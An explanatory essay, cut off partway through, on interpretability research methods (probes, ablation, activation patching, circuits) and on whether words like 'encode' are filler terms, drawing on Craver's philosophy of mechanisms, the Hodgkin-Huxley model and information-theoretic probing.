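# What "encode", "represent" and "cause" mean in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

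## Neural networks and mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by examining the numbers and operations inside them. A typical finding is "this layer encodes the sentiment of the text", where sentiment means whether the text is positive or negative. This statement is less clear than it looks about what the layer did with the sentiment when the network processed the text.

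*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained small classifiers to tell positive texts from negative ones using the internal states of Llama models, a family of language models from Meta. The middle layers gave the best results, with accuracy up to 14% higher than prompting the model for an answer. This shows that an outside classifier can recover sentiment from those layers, but not that the model uses it to produce its next word. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a study of the language model Qwen, states that its classifiers measure how much sentiment information can be recovered and leave open whether the unmodified model uses any of it. The word "encodes" fits whether or not the model uses the information. It becomes what the philosopher Carl Craver calls a filler term when it is used to name a step but not how the step happens. To find out whether the model uses the information,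 one has to know what a network contains and what researchers can do to it.

### One token through a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make the network's predictions on example data less wrong. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces for one input, so they differ from input to input. A neuron is a unit that holds one activation, and a layer is one stage of the calculation.

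Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer that receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models.

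The last token is "of". The network looks up a vector for it, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This starting vector contains nothing about Rome or the Colosseum, because "of" gets the same one in any sentence, apart from some information about position. By the end, the network has to have changed it into a vector from which it can calculate "Rome".

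A stack of blocks makes the difference; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of these blocks that most of the field now works with. At every token position there is a running total, the residual stream. Each attention layer and each MLP takes the current total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If h is the vector at our position when it enters a block, then

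h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and the attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions.) Written out over the whole stack, the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the attention layers and MLPs have added so far.

Only attention can move information about the Colosseum to the vector at "of". An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector at "of" by one weight matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "of" and every earlier position by another to get keys. A token's vector cannot draw on later positions. The scaled dot product of the query with each key gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The head uses those proportions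 to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "of". A head that gives most of its weight to the last piece of "Colosseum" therefore copies information about the landmark to "of". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from and what it copies are separable questions, because different weight matrices determine them.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes

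MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ stretches the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and W₂ brings the list back to its old length. The entries of the long list are the MLP's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

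After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. "Rome" has the highest probability. The network makes a prediction like this at every position, but only the last one is used to continue the text. The new token is added to the prompt, and the network runs again to predict the next one.

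### Why readable numbers do not explain

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can print them, record every activation, overwrite any of them and run the network again. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have no such access to a living brain. It may therefore seem odd that people call neural networks black boxes.

Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that a whole network could in principle be written down as a single gigantic function. This description would be mathematically complete but, on its own, useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a given context. The developers can't supply that explanation either, because they design the training process but don't plan the mechanisms behind the capabilities it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic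 Interpretability*. Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Neural networks may be even harder to interpret than the comparison with compiled programs suggests. A programmer divides a program into parts with specific jobs, but the visible parts of a network do not line up with jobs in that way. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that a single neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and Sharkey and colleagues note the same of attention heads. The residual stream is even harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating its entire coordinate system, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the network's behaviour exactly the same, so a single coordinate need not mean anything by itself. Many neurons also have to share the stream, since halfway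 through a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs in the earlier layers have about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

For these reasons, researchers often study directions in activation space, which are patterns across many activations, rather than single activations. Like a neuron, a head or a layer, a direction can count as a component, meaning a part of the network that somebody has singled out for study.

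### Probes, ablation, patching and circuits

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example that is small enough to demonstrate all the basic tools. A toy network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only an attention head and a neuron. In the first layer, the attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, the neuron responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" by raising the score of "Prize".

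A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Here they could record the activations at "Peace" after the first layer for many different phrases and train a probe to predict whether the previous word was "Nobel". The probe would succeed because the head has copied that word there. But a probe can also succeed when the network doesn't use the information. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

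Ablation replaces a component's contribution with a constant, either zero or the component's average over a dataset, to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If researchers ablate the head in the toy network, the score for "Prize" falls, so the completion depended on something the head supplied.

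Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run. In the toy network, we can save the head's output on "Nobel Peace" and substitute it for the head's output on "World Peace". The network then predicts "Prize", as it does for "Nobel Peace". Because the two phrases differ only in their first word, the patch tests what the head carries about that word and holds the rest constant, which an ablation cannot do.

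Patching works the same way in full-sized models. Lincroft and colleagues took the activation at the token "Tower" in layer 20 from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Which parts of a model patching identifies depends on the choice of the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre identifies the parts that process the landmark, whereas patching between an English prompt about the Colosseum and its Italian translation identifies those that process the language.

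A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that together contribute to a particular behaviour. More formally, it is part of a graph of the network's calculation, in which the nodes are components and the arrows show how results flow between them. In the toy case, the circuit contains the two word vectors, the head, the neuron and the arrows that join them. Researchers do not usually claim to have found the smallest sufficient set.

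### Entities, activities and organisation

The account of the toy circuit has a form that philosophers know from biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, studied how neurobiologists and molecular biologists explain things, and defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from some set-up to some end state. Entities are the things in the mechanism, and activities are what they do, which scientists usually name with verbs. Organisation covers where the entities are, how they fit together, and the order, rate and duration of their activities.

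Machamer and colleagues' main example is how the inside of a nerve cell turns from negative to positive. At rest, the inside sits at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a positive change in voltage spreads along the cell, it repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the membrane. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore. The protein then bends and moves hairpin-shaped pieces into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in and make the inside positive. The description names a thing and an activity at every stage. When scientists cannot name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, Machamer and colleagues describe the gap in the explanation as a missing arrow.

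Philosophers have since loosened the definition slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that drops the requirement of regularity, because some mechanisms run only once. In line with this version, a mechanism is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, along with the conditions under which it occurs, fails or changes. A mechanistic explanation describes the mechanism.

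The scheme applies fairly easily to neural networks. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lists neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation as candidate parts. The activities include copying, adding and setting negative values to zero. The organisation includes the order of the layers and which component receives which other component's output.

Machamer and colleagues observe that every field stops at entities and activities that it treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go below molecules and chemical bonds. Transformers differ greatly from biological systems here, because researchers know the bottom level, arithmetic, from the start. They lack a higher level at which it makes sense to say that a head copies a name or that a neuron detects a phrase. The toy network has such a level because its inventors put it there, but researchers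 have to find out whether a given behaviour of a large model has one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns against assuming that there is only one correct way to divide up a network.

### Predicting without explaining

A model can predict what a system will do without explaining how the system works. Philosophers call a model phenomenal when it describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and what alters them, but leaves out the relevant causal structure inside. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that a powder has a "hallucinogenic virtue" only redescribes its capacity to produce hallucinations.

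A second network trained to imitate a first network's sentiment judgements might agree with it on every test. It would then predict those judgements very well but explain very little about how the first network makes them, because networks that work differently can agree on the tests. One network might add up cheerful and gloomy words while the other also tracks what "not" applies to. They would agree on texts without negation but disagree on "not a good film". Someone who knew the mechanism could have said in advance where the errors would occur and which part of the network to change.

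Williams and colleagues argue that studying a neural network's behaviour is part of finding a mechanism, because careful tests of unusual cases and failures establish what the phenomenon is and rule out some accounts of how it arises.

### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, the term "mechanistic interpretability" was coined by Chris Olah, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. He first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts about image-recognition networks that began in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that most influence a classifier's output, which were meeting growing scepticism. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to reverse-engineering a program. Philosophers later linked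 the field to the life sciences. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) urged AI researchers to adopt the coordinated strategies those sciences use to discover mechanisms.

The word "mechanistic" has spread well beyond its first use, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current senses. The strict sense covers only work that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and some researchers would also require a complete causal pathway from input to output. A looser sense covers any study of a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural, with one covering the work of a particular community and the other covering interpretability research in general.

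Whether the sentiment study at the start of this discussion counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on which sense of the term is used. In the loose sense, training a classifier, or probe, on a model's middle layers is enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term for explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues likewise require a causal claim based on intervention, so for them a probe's success does not qualify until someone changes the direction the probe found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too.

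## Words that stand in for missing steps

The verb in "the protein opens a pore" stands for steps that a biologist can describe: a charged helix in the protein rotates, and a gap appears. "The middle layers encode sentiment" has the same grammatical form, but a researcher whose only evidence is a successful probe can't describe the steps that "encode" stands for.

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives seven examples of filler terms: "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". A writer can use any of them to indicate that a component does something at a certain step without describing what it does. Each word can also be precise. For example, "inhibit" is precise if it is short for "adds a negative number to the other neuron's input", but it is a filler term if the writer knows only that one neuron goes quiet when another is active.

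In research on how networks handle sentence structure, "filler" has an unrelated meaning. In role–filler binding, "dog" is the filler for the biter role in "the dog bit the postman", and the term does not imply that anyone's knowledge is incomplete.

### How a gap goes unnoticed

Craver calls a model of a mechanism with gaps in it a mechanism sketch. The author of a sketch can mark a gap openly, with a black box or a question mark, or can cover it with a filler term. Craver's case against covering it comes down to this:

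1. To explain a phenomenon mechanistically, one has to describe the activity that carries out each relevant step.
2. A filler term names a step whose activity is unknown.
3. The people who use the term forget that it is provisional.
4. So they believe that they understand the step, although they do not.

Philosophers have mostly disputed the demand for a description of every relevant activity, using the nerve impulse as their test case. We can only check case by case whether a particular word names an unknown activity. Craver says that if users of "encode" forget that the word is provisional, they have "only an illusion of understanding", but he does not measure how often this happens. He reports that neuroscientists mock those who build such models, calling them "boxologists", which suggests that at least some of their colleagues are not fooled.

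Diagrams make it easier to forget that steps are missing. A box labeled "encoding" looks just like a box for a part that somebody has found, and an arrow can hide an unknown process as well as any verb can. Craver points out that you can draw anything as boxes and arrows, so a diagram is no evidence that the system has those parts.

In Craver's view, a filler term is harmless while everyone treats it as a place-holder for future work, or if the writer could replace it with something the field already understands, which he calls a stock-in-trade item. His example is "coding" in DNA. A biologist who writes that a gene codes for a protein can describe the steps involved. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a ribosome moves along the copy three letters at a time, and at each triplet a transfer RNA brings the matching amino acid. Unlike the word "coding" alone, this account lets anyone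 with a table of the triplets work out that the sickle-cell mutation, which changes GAG to GTG in the gene, replaces glutamic acid with valine in the protein.

Fields differ in which terms they use without explanation. People who work on transformers can leave "softmax" unexplained because any of them can write down the formula. It is much less clear that they can leave "represent" unexplained.

### Incomplete is not the same as wrong

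Craver places models of mechanisms on a continuum. Phenomenal models are at one end and leave out the mechanism's inner workings altogether. Sketches come next. The ideally complete description is at the other end and includes every part, property, activity and feature of organisation relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Few if any such descriptions exist, and one would be of little use to people, who cannot keep track of so much detail. In practice people settle for a pragmatically complete model, which has enough detail to answer their question. Craver thinks explanation is still not a matter of taste, because people choose the question but the world determines which details are relevant to it.

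A separate scale concerns whether the model describes the real mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were at work. A how-actually model describes the ones that do produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and fit, to varying degrees, with what scientists already know about the parts.

A detailed explanation can still be false, but the two scales are easy to confuse because adding detail feels like getting closer to the truth. Craver gives the example of multiplying with two sticks marked logarithmically. Sliding one along the other adds lengths, which multiplies the numbers. This account of multiplication leaves out no steps, but it is false of nearly everyone who multiplies. The account "People recall products that they memorised at school and then somehow combine them" uses "somehow" in place of a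 missing step, but it may well be true as far as it goes.

### The equations of the nerve impulse

Craver's main case is the action potential, the brief jump in voltage with which nerve cells signal. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, studied it in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measures the current this takes. A positive shift in voltage, they found, makes the membrane permeable to sodium for a moment, and then more slowly to potassium, for as long as the shift lasts. They summed up the total current I through the membrane as

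I = C dV/dt + Gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + Gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + Gₗ(V − Vₗ)

where V is the voltage relative to its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. Each of the others multiplies a conductance, which measures how easily an ion gets through, by the force driving that ion. Gₖ is the largest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at the moment. Gₙₐ and m³h play the same parts for sodium, and the last term covers a small leak of other ions. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and each follows a rule of the form

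dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

in which αₙ and βₙ depend only on the voltage. The voltage therefore changes n, m and h, these change the currents, and the currents change the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fit their measurements, not because they knew the membrane's structure. Potassium conductance rises with a delay when the voltage shifts but falls without one when the voltage returns, and the fourth power of a simple variable reproduces both curves. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but not by enough to justify the extra complication. They also offered a physical interpretation, though they warned in the same paper that it was unlikely to be correct. In this interpretation, potassium can cross only where four charged particles are in position at once. If each is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴.

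Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to the voltage-clamp records, then calculated what a fibre would do without the clamp, and adjusted nothing to improve the match. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess a value and solve the equations with it. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity, so they tried new values until it returned to rest. This gave a speed of 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the same fibre. They also calculated the shape and size of the impulse, the threshold for triggering one (about 6 millivolts, compared with 8 in the experiment), and the interval afterwards in which the fibre will not fire again. The largest failure was that the calculated exchange of potassium ions in each impulse was too high, for which they had no satisfactory explanation.

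Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to treat the agreement between their equations and the membrane's behaviour as evidence for a mechanism. The equations might be just "an empirical description" of how permeability rises and falls over time, and very different equations would probably have predicted the behaviour just as well. A reader can use their equations to calculate how fast sodium permeability rises at any voltage, but not to learn what moves in the membrane or how that movement lets sodium through. Craver concludes that they had only an unknown conductance-changing process where the central part of the explanation should have been.

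Hodgkin and Huxley had begun with a much more specific idea, that a fat-soluble carrier molecule with a large negative charge would pick up one sodium ion at a time and ferry it across the membrane. The carriers' own movement should then have produced a large outward current before the inward one, but the recordings showed no sign of it. This how-possibly model failed because it was detailed enough to conflict with an experiment, whereas the claim that "the membrane changes its permeability" would have been compatible with any recording.

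### How "channel" came to name a structure

In the 1960s a younger generation, including Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille, proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates that swing open and shut. They called these pores channels. In recollections that Craver quotes, Hille says that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications at all.

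Craver treats "channel" at this stage as a filler term, which seems right. But the episode is a poor example of the illusion he warns about, because senior researchers in the field publicly insisted for years that the word was provisional. If anything, they were too strict, since the pores turned out to exist.

Evidence for ion channels came from several methods. Biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins, physiologists recorded the current through a single channel, and drugs and mutations altered the channels' behaviour. Independent detection of this kind is one of Craver's criteria for distinguishing real parts from fictional ones. "Activates" now stands for the rotation of a charged helix, and "inactivates" for the plugging of the pore by a ball of protein on a chain.

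The details also explained something the equations did not cover. Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned in 1952 that if charged particles move within the membrane, their movement should produce a small current of its own. They found none and concluded that any such current could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current. Later researchers detected it, and according to Craver it precisely equals the charge that the helix carries across the membrane as it rotates. This current seems to play no role in the nerve's signalling, but any rival account of the channel has to reproduce it.

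### Did the equations explain after all?

Craver's quotation of the disclaimer leaves out the next sentence, in which Hodgkin and Huxley say they consider it established that simple permeability changes in response to voltage are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fit. They therefore denied only that they had explained the permeability changes themselves.

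Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was explanatory even though it was partly fitted to data and Hodgkin and Huxley's guesses about particles were false. Its generalisations are invariant, meaning that they still hold when somebody intervenes on the system. The model is also modular, meaning that one relationship can be changed without disturbing the rest. For example, an experimenter can shift the sodium term by changing the sodium concentration outside the fibre and leave the potassium term as it was. Craver (2008), in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, defends Hodgkin and Huxley's disclaimer against Weber and maintains that explaining means describing mechanisms.

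Levy (2014) raises a more fundamental objection in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, where he denies that the missing detail was a gap. On this view, Hodgkin and Huxley's model is an abstraction, which omits information because the explanation is better without it, rather than a sketch, which omits information that would improve the explanation. Levy argues that they needed only a skeletal picture to get from molecules to the behaviour of a whole fibre. In this picture, there are many gates, each either open or closed, which act independently and have a probability of opening that depends on the voltage.

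We can predict the fibre's conductance without knowing how each gate works. If N gates are each open with probability p, about Np of them are open at any moment, give or take √(Np(1 − p)). With 10,000 gates and p = ½, this is 5,000 give or take 50, a variation of one per cent. The conductance is therefore smooth even though each gate is random, and this holds whether a gate works by a rotating helix or in some other way.

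Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out their carrier hypothesis, and they found that warming the fibre speeds up the rise in sodium conductance but hardly changes its maximum, as expected if heat makes gates move faster without adding more of them. The main confirmation came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher recorded from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. The current through one channel jumped up and down in steps at random moments, and the sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the current of a whole cell. As Levy stresses, nobody had to know the channel's structure to make these recordings. They filled any gap in the equations that mattered for the shape of the impulse, before the chemistry was worked out.

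Levy concedes that the equations do not explain how a gate opens, so he and Craver disagree less than they seem to. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, suggests that they have different phenomena in mind. In a thin sense, the action potential is the voltage spike that physiologists had known since the nineteenth century, and Hodgkin and Huxley explained it. In a thick sense, it includes whatever the molecules are doing, and they had only a sketch of that. Pence adds that in current accounts of the sodium channel, "conformational change" plays much the same role that "inactivation" once did, so if an explanation requires every term to be filled in, nobody has explained the action potential yet.

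Singam and Saraswat (2025) continue the dispute in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?* They side with Craver, arguing that Hodgkin and Huxley were looking for molecular mechanisms and that only such details give full control over the phenomenon. This fairly describes the equations' limits, since nobody could have used them to design a molecule that fits the mouth of the pore. But the equations did give a good deal of control over the spike, and it seems perverse to call them unexplanatory because that control was incomplete.

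Pence's distinction implies that we can't tell whether a term is filler until someone specifies which phenomenon is being explained. "Sodium permeability rises" is harmless in an explanation of the voltage spike, because the reader needs only the size and timing of the rise. In an explanation of permeability itself, the same phrase is a filler term that stands in for missing steps.

### Components without operations

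In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues apply Craver's argument to research on neural networks. They say that a great many studies use ablation or activation patching to find the components a behaviour depends on, then treat the location of those components as the explanation. Researchers may find a neuron that affects the output without specifying what operation it performs, or map a whole circuit without breaking it down into parts that each perform one step in a sequence. Vilas and colleagues give examples but don't count such studies, and they also name studies that did the decomposition properly.

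In the toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", ablating the attention head lowers the score of "Prize". That result alone lets us say "the head produces the completion", but not how it does so. The head might copy the word "Nobel", as its inventors intended, or it might add a signal that some capitalised word came before. Ablating either kind of head would produce the same drop, but a network with the second kind would also complete "World Peace" with "Prize".

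Vilas and colleagues warn that people tend to fill such gaps with whatever role seems natural, and get it wrong. They suspect this happened with the editing of facts in language models, where researchers who found the layers that carry a fact could not reliably tell from this where to change it. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were causally involved in processing speech, but they understood what each structure does only after somebody proposed the computational steps.

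### Deleting the word

There is a simple way to find out whether a verb is a filler term. Delete it, and write down what goes in, what operation the component applies and what comes out. Here are four sentences after this treatment:

| Sentence | What goes in | Operation | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy network's head copies "Nobel" | The vector at "Nobel" | Multiply by the head's weight matrices and add to the stream at "Peace" | A vector at "Peace" that also carries "Nobel" |
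| The sodium channel inactivates | An open pore | A ball of protein on a chain moves into the pore's mouth | A blocked pore |
| The membrane becomes permeable to sodium (in 1952) | A positive shift in voltage | ? | A higher sodium conductance |
| The middle layers encode sentiment (on a probe's evidence) | The vectors for a text | ? | Activations from which a probe can predict the sentiment |

"Copies" and "inactivates" are shorthand for steps that can be filled in. The other two rows are missing the middle step. The question mark is better than the verb there because readers won't mistake it for an explanation.

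The test is easy to cheat with neural networks. The middle column was blank for the nerve membrane in 1952, but for a network one can always fill it with arithmetic, by saying that the layers "encode" sentiment by multiplying vectors by matrices and setting negative numbers to zero. This is correct, but it is equally true of everything else the layers do. So the entries have to be in the same terms as the phenomenon, and the operation has to show why a particular input leads to a particular output. For sentiment, it would have to show why "not a good film" comes out negative.

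Vilas and colleagues work through an example that meets this standard, the recall of facts. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The network receives the first two and must supply the third. In their candidate algorithm, the subject boosts the scores of everything associated with France, the relation boosts the scores of everything associated with capitals, and the pair gives a further boost. The network combines these boosts and outputs the attribute with the highest total, which is Paris, because Rome and Bordeaux do not receive all of them.

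"Boosts" could itself be a filler term, so the test applies again. Vilas and colleagues propose that a key–value memory does the boosting, and that an MLP can implement one. In the formula W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, each row of W₁ is a key. If the vector h at "France" matches the key, their dot product is large and σ lets it through. The MLP then adds the corresponding column of W₂, the value, to the stream, which raises the scores of French attributes. The explanation is now in terms of multiplication and addition, with no filler terms left to delete.

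They use "encode" themselves when they predict that some vectors in the first matrix will "encode values that highly activate with subject tokens". This means that certain rows of W₁ have large dot products with the vectors at subject tokens. Anyone with the weights can check this, so "encode" is as harmless here as "coding" is when applied to DNA.

An account that spells out the steps behind every verb can still be a how-possibly model, like the two sticks that multiply. A network might recall capitals in some other way, and Vilas and colleagues call the algorithm a candidate. They want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to show that the mechanism was absent if it were, and suggest trying the method on systems whose design is known. They also want predictions that differ between trained and untrained networks.

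Researchers can still share explanations that have missing steps. Vilas and colleagues think such sketches can guide research well, provided that people keep in mind the fuller explanation each sketch is meant to become. In the sentiment example, researchers need only say that a probe can recover sentiment from the middle layers, but that nobody has yet shown how the layers make it recoverable.

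## What "encode" means

A researcher who writes that "the middle layers encode sentiment" may mean that the activations carry information about sentiment, so that anyone who knew them could guess the sentiment better than by chance. The researcher may instead mean that a particular kind of reader, such as a linear probe, can extract the sentiment from the activations, or that some process in the network computed the sentiment and stored it there. A successful probe shows that a reader of its kind can extract the property, which implies that the activations carry information about it. It does not show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have done so itself.

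Recent papers use "encode" in different ways. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding as carrying more than some minimum of information, whether or not any given reader can extract it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is stricter and allows "encoded by the model" only when researchers know that the model uses the information.

### Information at no cost

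Mutual information makes "carries information" exact. Let T be the property and R the activations. The entropy of T,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

measures in bits how uncertain we are about the property before we look at anything. If half of a set of film reviews are positive, it is one bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activations, and the mutual information is the difference:

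I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If we can be certain of the answer from the activations for every review, the mutual information is one bit. If we can be only 90% sure each time, it is about 0.53 bits.

The data processing inequality limits what a layer can carry. If the network calculates R from the text S and nothing else, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

because anyone who has the text could calculate the activations and make whatever guess they allow. The same holds from each layer to the next. The classifiers in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* did best on the middle layers, but those layers, taken as a whole, cannot have contained more information about sentiment than the earlier ones. The information must have been in a form, or at a position, that suited the classifiers better.

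A network's layers could still lose information about its input, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assumed that BERT, an early language model from Google, produces different activations for every sentence. If so, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that, on this definition of "encode", looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical", since we already know the answer.

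*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a version of the assumption for transformers that predict the next token. If the initial weights are random and the network's functions are smooth enough, then with probability one, two different prompts have different final vectors at their last token. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of landing in. Some weights make the distance positive, so it is not zero everywhere. Gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where it is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer. For two prompts to share a vector, someone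 would have to choose the weights deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

By this standard, even an untrained network with random weights encodes a text's sentiment, its language, the number of commas in it and whether it mentions Rome. The vector at a single position can be an exception because it cannot draw on later tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. For example, the vector at "not" in "not a good film" contains no information about "good" beyond what could be guessed from "not".

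Nikolaou and colleagues think their theorem gives probing a sound foundation, because missing information can't explain a failed probe. But the theorem also makes a successful probe less informative, since the information had to be there. The differences that carry the information can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

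How much of a prompt can be recovered from a layer's vectors depends on what reads them. One method takes the vectors at all positions, runs the network on candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the matching vector, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A method that can run the whole network repeatedly can recover the full text, but the network's own next layer processes the vectors only once.

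### Two random bits

Suppose a layer holds two independent random bits, a and b. Their XOR is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing the layer's values removes one bit of uncertainty about the XOR, leaving none, so the mutual information between the layer and the XOR is one bit.

A linear probe calculates a score w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 if the score is positive. The fourth column below shows one of the best such probes, which is wrong only when both bits are 1.

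| a | b | XOR | a + b − ½ | σ(a + b) − 2σ(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1½ | 0 |

No choice of weights gets all four cases right. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). A perfect probe would need the first sum to be zero or less and the second to be positive.

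The last column is the output of an MLP with two neurons, where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network adds this output to the stream as a third coordinate, a linear probe can read the XOR from it without error. The MLP changes the format of the information but leaves the mutual information at one bit.

*Use and usability*, a review by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), calls information usable if its format suits the later parts of the system that read it. The review stresses that usability always depends on what we assume about those parts. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract that information until the brain has processed the signal further.

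A nonlinear probe could score 100% on the layer before the MLP, but it would do so by computing the XOR itself. Saying "the layer encodes the XOR" would then wrongly attribute the probe's computation to the layer.

### Separating the probe's work from the network's

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried several ways to tell whether a probe's accuracy came from information in the vectors or from what the probe itself had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising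 its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe was right on 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was right on 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify.

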